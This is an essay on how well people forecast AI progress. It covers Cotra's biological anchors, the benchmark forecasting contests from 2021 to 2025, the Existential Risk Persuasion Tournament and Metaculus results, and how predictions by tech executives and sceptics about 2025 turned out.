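Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's argument did not require modern deep learning to be the final method. She had written that the analysis could give a useful median "even if TAI is produced through a very different path". In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he valued the method mainly for setting rough limits on the date. That is a sensible way to use it, but Cotra did publish a median, which people quoted.

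Cotra assumed that developers would get most of their progress from more computation and steady improvements to neural networks, and so far they have. Yudkowsky expected the methods of 2020 to seem outdated soon, which has proved less accurate. But he was right that better methods can change the amount of computation needed faster than any comparison with a brain would suggest.

None of this tests the biological estimates themselves, because nobody has built a general AI and found out how much computation it took. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply to Alexander, argues that the computation needed was the hard part and that Cotra got it "seriously wrong", but it is too early to say so. The input that clearly failed was about methods, and that error would have produced the same late date even if Cotra had picked 10³⁵ at random instead of deriving it from biology.

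Yudkowsky's better argument is that the estimates vary so widely. The middle values of the six hypotheses run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, so the comparisons with biology narrowed the answer only to within a factor of ten trillion. The earliest and latest dates were more than thirty years apart at the growth Cotra assumed, but are only about twelve years apart at the faster growth Epoch AI measured. Whether the estimate is based on a lifetime or the whole of evolution therefore matters much less than it seemed to in 2020, when Cotra spent most of her effort on that choice. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had already criticized the report for giving the other inputs too little attention.

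Faster growth also means that some of the hypotheses can be tested fairly soon. If Epoch AI's rate has held since 2020, effective computation passed the middle of the lifetime estimate in about 2025 without producing transformative AI. Cotra gave that hypothesis only 5%, so this is little evidence against her overall forecast. On the same assumption, effective computation will reach the middle of the short-horizon estimate, which she weighted at 20%, around 2028. Her range for that estimate is wide enough that a lack of transformative AI that year wouldn't rule it out.

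Kokotajlo used Cotra's model without its comparisons to biology. He recalls going through her spreadsheet when it came out, changing each input to what he thought was right, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, the forecaster must be choosing the inputs by intuition. Kokotajlo thinks that working with the model changed his intuition, though he admits it is hard to be sure which came first.

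## Forecasting contests on AI tests, 2021 to 2025

It will be years before anyone can properly score Cotra's forecast of transformative AI, but several organisations have run contests on questions that could be settled much sooner, such as the best score an AI system would get on a particular test by the following June. Participants had to give probabilities, and they usually had something to gain by being accurate. The results show how well people forecast AI a few years ahead, and whether specialists did better than superforecasters.

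### The MATH benchmark

The biggest surprise came on MATH, a mathematics benchmark that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It contains 12,500 problems from American school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. In one problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different pairs he could choose (seven). Every problem has a single final answer, so a program can mark the answers.

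The best model, a version of GPT-2 with extra training in mathematics, scored 6.9%, and the largest GPT-3 scored 5.2%. For comparison, six university students each tried 20 of the problems, with an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and one who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that building bigger models would not be a practical way to raise the score, and wrote that large gains would need "new algorithmic advancements". They assumed that the score would rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. Their smallest GPT-2 had 0.1 billion parameters and scored 5.4%, and the largest had 1.5 billion and scored 6.9%, a gain of about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 6.9% to 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases. The model would then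 have roughly 10³⁵ parameters, the figure in their paper, compared with about 10¹¹ for GPT-3.

The arithmetic is correct, but the trend it extends rests on very little evidence. All the scores were within a point and a half of each other, and the models failed nearly every problem. They also did slightly worse when they wrote out a solution before answering than when they answered immediately. A reader in 2021 could easily have assumed this was true of language models in general, but it was true only of weak ones.

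### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had helped create MATH, commissioned a contest to find out how fast other people expected benchmark scores to rise. It ran on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accuracy. Entrants forecast the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, giving a probability distribution rather than a single best guess. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four dates. Hypermind typically pays by a rule that, like Brier's, gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate their confidence.

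Besides MATH, the contest covered MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school to professional level. Random guessing scores about 25%, and GPT-3 had scored 44%. One of the other two benchmarks tested whether a system could recognise actions in short videos, and the other tested whether it could classify small images altered to fool it.

The entrants' combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7% on MATH, but the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU they forecast 57%, and the result was 68%. According to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter Cotra contributes to, the entrants had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would get above 20% on MATH. They did better on the image and video tests. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than they expected, and resistance to altered images improved somewhat more slowly, but both results were within the range they had considered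 possible.

In June 2022, the MATH score was already close to the 52% that forecasters had predicted for June 2025. Even that forecast had seemed high to Steinhardt, who wrote in 2021 that he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that solved more than half the problems. By 2025, the best models solved over 97% of a 500-problem sample from the test.

### Why the result was so far outside the range

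The 50.3% came from Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM with further training on mathematical and scientific text. Google published it on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The previous best score was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Forecasting the record score on a given day partly means forecasting when somebody will publish. But the timing explains only part of the error, because the entrants expected only 21% by June 2023.

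Minerva had far fewer than 10³⁵ parameters. It wrote out its working, tried each problem many times, and gave the answer it reached most often. Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore right, strictly speaking, that size alone would not be enough. But the improvements in method were fairly simple, and one of them, writing out the steps, had made their own models worse.

Scores on a test like MATH can also jump because a model has to get every step of a problem right. Suppose a typical problem takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 77% of the time solves 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%, of the problems, while one that gets each step right 93% of the time solves about half. LeCun used the same formula to argue that long answers almost always go wrong, but it also implies that a modest gain in reliability per step can produce a large gain in score, so extending a straight line from 7% was unlikely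 to work.

The entrants could also have found precedents for a rapid rise. A reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an older test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Nobody in 2021 could have known that MATH scores would rise similarly, but a forecaster who knew about LAMBADA would have struggled to justify a near-zero chance of a score above 20%.

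The platform, Hypermind, was partly to blame. It sometimes limited how wide a distribution people could enter, so an entrant who was very unsure had to enter a forecast that was more confident than they were. One participant also complained that it displayed the current score next to the question, which probably drew uninformed entrants towards that score. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record who published his entries, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that his range for MMLU would have included the result if he could have made it wider. For MATH, he thought the result of 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

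The platform made the miss look worse but didn't cause it. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded group of forecasters, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026, using software that accepted any distribution. The 50.3% score was at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast, and it was reached four years earlier.

Steinhardt thought AI researchers would probably have done worse than the contest's forecasters. The forecasts for MATH were higher than he had expected, and he considered himself more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues. When his group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. He admitted that this evidence was anecdotal, because hardly any researchers had written down their forecasts.

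### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, after an hour-long exercise with his research group. By that June, OpenAI had reached 69.6% on MATH with a version of GPT-4, and GPT-4 itself had scored 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. Metaculus users had made similar forecasts, which he judged slightly better than his.

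Hypermind's entrants made their second set of forecasts a month after Steinhardt made his, when they could have read what he wrote. Their range for MATH was narrower than his and still included the result. On MMLU, the result was far outside their range for the second year running. Steinhardt had remarked in July that their median, then 72.5%, looked too low. He calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models could give 74.2%.

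Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed ways that scores on MATH might improve and estimated how much each would add. He had expected only some of these improvements to happen, but most did. He had also forgotten, surprisingly for a specialist, that developers usually train a bigger model on more data, which raises its score further.

His view of experts also changed. In 2022 he had thought they were worse than the paid forecasters, but he was relying on hallway conversations. When some experts registered formal forecasts, with a little money at stake, they did reasonably well. The experts who register may be the better ones. Still, many of the experts quoted elsewhere in this history, including Hinton, were also speaking informally and might have given more careful answers in a contest.

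People still argued about which scores should count. OpenAI's team had gained about ten more points with a method for choosing among its model's answers, but had trained that method on problems the contest ruled out. Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3%. One of the benchmark's creators objected that the questions assumed no calculator. Answers to the hardest competition problems are often whole numbers below 1,000, so a program can sometimes find the right one by trying them all, without doing much mathematics. He was right about the test, but someone who wanted to know whether AI could soon do a student's homework would have cared more about the higher score.

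### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, climate and biology. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages in which participants forecast, argued and revised their answers. They earned rewards for their own accuracy and for writing arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

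Participants could change their answers until 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 by then, so a few people already knew part of what the others were forecasting. One participant, who also entered the Hypermind contest, later said he had stayed out of the questions on MMLU because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of the questions were about AI tests: MATH, MMLU, the Olympiad, and QuALITY, a reading test with questions about long passages. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what happened, as reported by the institute. The last row is the product of the four probabilities.

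| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| The QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| All four, if independent | 0.20% | 0.003% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' forecasts a 1 in 32,000 chance. Someone who had trusted both groups equally beforehand should then favour the experts by about 65 to one.

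But all four depended on the pace of progress in language models. If nothing else had affected them, the joint chance could have been as high as the figures for Olympiad gold alone, 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The odds in favour of the experts would then be less than four to one. The actual odds are somewhere between about four to one and 65 to one, and probably nearer four.

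The products also look worse than they are for a reason that has nothing to do with shared causes. Each of these figures is presumably the probability of a result at least as high, or as early, as the real one. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, such a figure is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, so 21.4% isn't a miss at all. Multiplying four of them nearly always gives a small number, and half the time it gives one below 2.5%. If x is the product and L = −ln x, the chance that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a product that low on four independent questions is:

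P = x × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6)

For the experts, x is 0.002 and L is 6.2, so P is about 13%. For the superforecasters, P is about 0.8%. The experts' record on AI is therefore only a little disappointing, while the superforecasters' is poor. Even the superforecasters' record is better than 0.8% suggests, because the questions shared a cause and so their outcomes were correlated. But correlation doesn't excuse their Olympiad forecast, because they gave that single outcome a probability of only 2.3%.

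### Equal overall, unequal on AI

Across all 38 questions, the two kinds of forecaster were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant's.

The questions on climate technology help explain how the superforecasters caught up. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. The experts on both climate and AI predicted faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters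 did, and their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate.

This suggests that superforecasters tend to doubt that things will change quickly, which is a good habit in most subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants of either kind failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. These rules did well because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. The same habit made forecasts less accurate on AI benchmarks, where scores rose by tens of points in a year.

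Some superforecasters also hadn't kept up with the news. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, though Minerva had reached 50.3% at about that time. They raised their forecasts a good deal in later stages. One participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The AI experts' median for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's.

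Discussion didn't always improve the forecasts. Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups ended up expecting the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. The experts had started much higher and lowered their estimates after talking to the superforecasters, who raised theirs a little. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument did not materially change either side's views on the risk of catastrophe, the tournament's main subject.

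The short-term questions can't yet settle whom to believe about the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and how dangerous they thought AI, or anything else, would be by 2100. A harder test comes in 2030, when the questions due include whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

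The case for preferring experts on AI is based on four related questions, so it is suggestive at best. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tracking researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets separately on questions six to 24 months ahead, which would provide many more results to compare.

### What the Olympiad gold was worth

Around the end of 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had a well-known argument online about whether AI would improve smoothly, as Christiano expected, or in sudden leaps. To have a prediction they could check, each gave a probability that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano said 8%, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%.

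Yudkowsky had given gold a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so anybody who had trusted them equally should have favoured Yudkowsky by two to one once the gold came. Had there been no gold, they should have favoured Christiano by only 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to one. Two to one is a modest shift, and neither man thought gold was likely. The result is also weak evidence about whether progress comes in leaps, because someone could expect progress to be smooth but faster. Christiano's 8% was close to the tournament experts' 8.6%, and both men gave gold a much better chance than the superforecasters did.

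In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. Epoch AI argued in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that this revealed little about new AI capabilities. An Olympiad paper normally has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rated the difficulty of the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50, a rating that only two other problems since 2000 have matched.

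AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. In May 2025 Google said that one of its models had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national competition, and in 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved an Olympiad problem rated 40. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available before the contest, solved the problem rated 25 and earned substantial partial credit on two others, though it needed many attempts. The sixth problem was so hard that no model found even the right answer. The exam had no problems of difficulty between the first five and the sixth, where new ability would have shown.

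Epoch AI also examined the solutions. The problem that was easiest for people was awkward for the models. It concerns lines covering a triangle of dots, and a person can see that removing one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, but the models took paragraphs of algebra to establish this. In the problem rated 25, the obvious approach works, and the models used it much as people do. Epoch AI was more impressed by the models' reliability. They had one submission for each problem, and no program could check a proof written in ordinary language, yet all five proofs were free of logical gaps.

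The article's argument is persuasive about July 2025, but it isn't a good defense of the 2022 forecasts. It compares the gold medal with what AI could do a few months earlier, which the tournament's participants had not expected either. If models could already solve such problems before the contest, the forecasts look worse, if anything.

The lopsided paper limits how much can be concluded from one resolved question. Each problem is worth seven points. On a normal paper, with two hard problems, the same models might have solved only four, for 28 points. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry scored 28 and missed gold by one point, although they took far longer over some problems than students are allowed. With the same technology, a slightly different paper could have moved the first gold to 2024 or 2026. Superforecasters gave gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance. If it had come a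 year later, they would have looked right, but they would still have been badly wrong about how good AI would be at mathematics.

Winning one medal also doesn't show that a model can solve every kind of Olympiad problem. *MathNet* (2026) collects 30,676 Olympiad-level problems from 47 countries, some of them with diagrams. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% on its problem-solving test and GPT-5 scored 69.3%. Newer models have appeared since, so these scores are probably out of date, but they suggest that five correct proofs on a favourable exam slightly overstated what the models of that time could do.

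### The Metaculus tournament and the choice of questions

A tournament that asked about more than test scores complicates the impression that forecasters simply expected too little progress. Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run it in 2019, with prizes and 111 questions about AI progress, some due within six months and some after more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

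The questions fell into four groups. The first was about benchmark scores. The second was about computing power, such as the amount a graphics chip would provide per dollar or the combined total of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. The third was about the number of new papers in various branches of machine learning, and the fourth was about economic measures such as the market value of technology companies.

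For each question, Prieto found where the true value fell in Metaculus's predicted distribution. If forecasters have no bias, the true values should be spread evenly across the percentiles. He found no evidence of bias over all 69 questions. When he looked at each group separately, however, he found that benchmark scores had risen faster than Metaculus predicted, while computation and the number of papers had grown more slowly. The economic forecasts were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

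The errors had cancelled out, so the finding of "no bias" depended on the mix of questions. Prieto might have reported that Metaculus underestimated AI progress if there had been twice as many questions about benchmarks, or overestimated it if there had been twice as many about papers. The mix of questions may also partly explain why Dillon's earlier study of Metaculus found weak signs of too much optimism, while forecasters in Steinhardt's contest were not nearly optimistic enough.

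AI did surprisingly well on tests, while the attention, hardware and money around it grew less than people expected. This could be another case of capability advancing faster than its effects, which would fit what happened with radiologists. Prieto considers this reading but gives good reasons to be careful with it. Most of the supercomputers on the list run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics chips. The number of papers published in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast the field is growing.

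The computation result doesn't contradict the Persuasion Tournament, where both groups expected far too little spending on training. A forecaster could be too optimistic about a public list of supercomputers and still have no idea how much OpenAI or Google was about to spend. Training runs matter much more to AI progress, so the errors in forecasting them are more worrying.

Metaculus was also less accurate in this tournament than usual. Prieto used a logarithmic score on which higher is better and a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely gets zero. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions about quantities, although about 70% of the tournament's forecasts scored above zero. The questions may just have been harder. Accuracy did not fall on questions with longer to run or rise on those with more forecasters, though every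 question had at least 25 forecasters.

When Metaculus was too optimistic, it tended to be very wrong. For a calibrated forecaster, the true value should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as it falls below the 10th. Here it fell below the 10th more often. Prieto saw no common cause behind the worst misses. He also didn't think they were near misses, because none seemed to depend on a last-minute paper, as the 2022 MATH result had.

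His last caveat is that most of the 69 questions came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after, and he wrote that those months already felt like a different period. Companies have since spent far more on AI hardware, so forecasters might well underestimate the answers to a new set of questions about computation.

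## Forecasts for 2025, made in 2024 and 2025

By late 2024, AI forecasters could look back on several years of misses. People who forecast benchmark scores a year ahead now did quite well, but they badly underestimated how much money AI companies would make. Several executives still overpromised, and some sceptics still underestimated AI progress.

### A survey about the end of 2025

In late 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, began asking people eleven questions about the state of AI at the end of 2025. It found most of its 421 respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. After the results were known, Epoch AI reviewed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

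The respondents were unusual even among people who work in AI. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in the field, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, whereas the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024 gave a median of 2042. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

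Five of the questions were about benchmarks. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December, while people were still answering, so three of the benchmarks have two starting scores.

| Benchmark | Task | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Improve machine learning code (an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in Python software | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
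| Cybench | Solve problems from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Do simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Solve very hard mathematics problems | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were far better than the ones Hypermind's entrants made in 2021. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of including the result. The result fell within about 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified and 70% of those for Cybench, so the respondents' confidence as a group was about right.

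The FrontierMath forecast was less precise than it looks. The median forecast was about 30% below the result among people who answered before o3 and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. These errors offset each other when the answers were pooled, as opposite errors had in the Metaculus tournament, so the combined forecast was almost exactly right. The starting score of 24% also came from OpenAI's own tests, while Epoch AI, whose scores are often lower, measured the result.

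The OSWorld forecast missed by more than Epoch AI first thought. Epoch AI described the forecast as fairly close when it believed the result was 66.3%, then corrected the result to 72.6%. The benchmark's developers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from December 2025 aren't quite comparable with scores from 2024.

The respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Some respondents argued that developers trained their models specifically for the benchmark, and others that scores rise quickly once they pass 50%. Epoch AI found both arguments sensible and was puzzled that the score stopped at about 81%. It doubted that faulty problems were the cause, because it estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty.

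OpenAI later reported a larger share of faulty problems. According to The Decoder's "OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on", it audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct answers. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass these, the highest possible score would be 84%, and the median forecast of 88% could not have come true. The real ceiling is a little less clear, because models had between them solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in models' training data, which might explain how they passed faulty tests.

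### Why Cybench was missed

Only a few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, so Epoch AI had to guess why the forecasts were wrong. Many of them wrote that the tasks looked hard, but didn't extend the trend in the scores. Others expected companies to withhold good results. A high score on hacking tasks suggests that a model could help with real attacks, which could bring unwelcome attention from governments and the press.

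But Anthropic did publish its result. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had set up, or 82%. The respondents who had expected secrecy were wrong about what companies would disclose, which is a separate question from what models could do.

The same expectation may have affected another set of answers. OpenAI rated its models' ability to do four kinds of harm as low, medium, high or critical, and respondents gave the probability that each rating would go up. The median was 60% for cyberattacks and 65% for acting autonomously, and both ratings rose from low to medium. The median was only 30% for helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and that rating rose from medium to high. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, before the year ended.

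Those three answers have a Brier score of (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three related questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but the weapons forecast shows a specific mistake. Respondents argued that a model was unlikely to invent a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also meet OpenAI's definition of "high" by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 did so.

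### Revenue and public concern

The survey's worst forecast was for the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Respondents expected $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% confidence ranges included the actual figure.

AI Digest had given respondents a starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which included an old number for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the old number accounts for roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold instead of 3.4-fold.

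Ajeya Cotra finished third in the survey. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she reported that she had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue, predicting only about $17 billion. She noted that AI forecasters are usually accused of the opposite, underestimating test scores and overestimating how useful the systems are.

The reverse happened with radiology and driverless cars, where capability was well ahead of use. Customers need no new hardware or licence to use a language model, so a company can start paying for one much sooner than it can replace a fleet of taxis. Revenue shows that customers are buying the product, but not how much they benefit from it.

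Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, however. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure rose only from about 0.4% to 0.6%. A few had forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety worries to become a major political issue that year.

The survey did not help settle when general AI will arrive. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher FrontierMath scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate on benchmarks overall. Someone who believes that benchmarks leave out most of what matters can expect scores to rise very fast and still think general AI is decades away.

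### What Musk, Altman and Amodei said

In 2024 Elon Musk wrote, "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts, judged this "mostly false", but noted that the forecast is hard to grade because AI systems are so good at some things and so bad at others. Musk's "probably" makes the error only slightly smaller, since it still means more than an even chance. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a few teenagers solved the sixth problem and no model did, even though mathematics was one of AI's strongest areas.

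Musk then moved the date, as he had with driverless cars. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, meaning an AI "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year or, if not, "next year for sure". This new forecast, whose deadline is the end of 2026, is bolder and less hedged than the one that had just failed.

In "Reflections", an essay from January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. The word "may" makes this forecast very hard to prove wrong, and the quotation marks around "join the workforce" make it even harder to say what would count as fulfilling it.

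Agents did arrive, but mainly in programming, so Altman was right about one occupation. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which could book a trip on a website, struggled to attract many users. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Sales of a programming tool don't establish the stronger half of Altman's claim, that the companies using agents would be producing materially more by December.

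Dario Amodei's forecast was the easiest to check because he gave a number and a deadline. In March 2025 he said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do. Taylor marked the 90 percent forecast false, taking September 2025 as the end of the six months.

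Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. If he meant the whole industry's, he was clearly wrong. In April 2025, the heads of Microsoft and Alphabet said AI was writing 20% to 30% of Microsoft's code and well over 30% of Google's, and these companies were among the world's keenest users of AI. For the forecast to come true, both would have had to roughly triple those shares in five months, and thousands of slower companies would have had to catch up with them.

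His own company came much closer. In October 2025 Amodei said that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. Anthropic's "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (reviewed and added to its software) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The share was therefore probably below 90% at the forecast's deadline in September 2025, eight months earlier, unless Amodei was also counting drafts and throwaway scripts.

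The companies reported all these shares themselves, and nobody outside can check them. Even on the reading kindest to Amodei, he was about a year early. But a rise from a few per cent to over 80% in fifteen months is remarkably fast, and few of the people who mocked his forecast in 2025 had predicted anything like it.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to how much faster the work gets done. Suppose a programmer spends 40% of her time writing code, and AI does 90% of that writing for her. She saves 36% of her time, so she works 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6, times as fast. If checking the AI's code takes 20% of her original time, she works only 1 / 0.84, or about 1.2, times as fast as she did without AI.

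Taylor found that most of the forecasts about 2025 in the collection had overestimated progress, but warned of a selection effect, because people who make striking near-term forecasts tend to expect rapid progress. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Another expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the best was 37.2%.

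However, AI companies have sometimes forecast too little progress. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected AI to be capable of making "very small discoveries" in 2026. If even a fraction of the mathematics OpenAI released this October holds up, that forecast was much too low.

Anthropic has made a much bolder forecast, that systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines will emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance, though it praised Anthropic for making a forecast at all.

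### The wall of 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that progress was slowing. The Information's "OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows" described a forthcoming OpenAI model, code-named Orion, that improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Altman replied on X, "there is no wall."

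The reports were mostly accurate about pretraining. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and many users found it only a little better than GPT-4. A year later, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no leading company had trained a substantially bigger model since, but they weren't at all sure because companies now publish so little about computation.

People who concluded that AI as a whole was stalling were wrong. Developers had already found another way to improve their models, reinforcement learning after pretraining, and o3 appeared about six weeks after the first reports. Epoch AI's "AI capabilities progress has sped up" found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The score was about 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in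 September 2026.

These reports therefore repeated an error from 2022, when Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. One way of improving models was producing smaller gains, and readers assumed that all the others were too.

### The bear case of March 2025

In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis, who worries that advanced AI could kill everyone, made a more careful argument for a slowdown. He expected language models to become useful tools but not general intelligence. He accepted that pretraining would keep making models better at predicting text, but thought this would have less and less to do with general intelligence. He argued that reinforcement learning would work where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, but would not carry over to much else. Several readers who agreed with the overall picture gave it a 60% to 80% chance of being right.

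Unlike many sceptics he included predictions that people could test within a year or two.

| Prediction in March 2025 | Evidence by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath will "mostly" be beaten by the end of 2025, though it could take years | 40.7% at the end of 2025, and close to full marks on its hardest tier in September 2026 |
| GPT-5 will improve less on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 did on GPT-4 | Not really tested, because GPT-5 was probably not a bigger model |
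| Reports of AI making discoveries on its own will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics |
| Agents will still get stuck in loops and lose track of long tasks | Much less true of games and programming, still true of many practical jobs |
| Language models will not lead to general AI | Open |

The bearish forecaster was too optimistic about FrontierMath. He mainly expected models to beat it within ten months, but it took about eighteen months. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the hardest tier and then solved the last remaining problem, according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026).

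The prediction about GPT-5 is a "plan" in Armstrong and Sotala's sense. Ruthenis described a model trained with about a hundred times as much computation as GPT-4, and nobody is known to have built one by 2025. He also guessed, almost correctly, that OpenAI would give the name GPT-5 to a combination of its existing products. Lifland and Kokotajlo write that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably all built on the same pretrained model.

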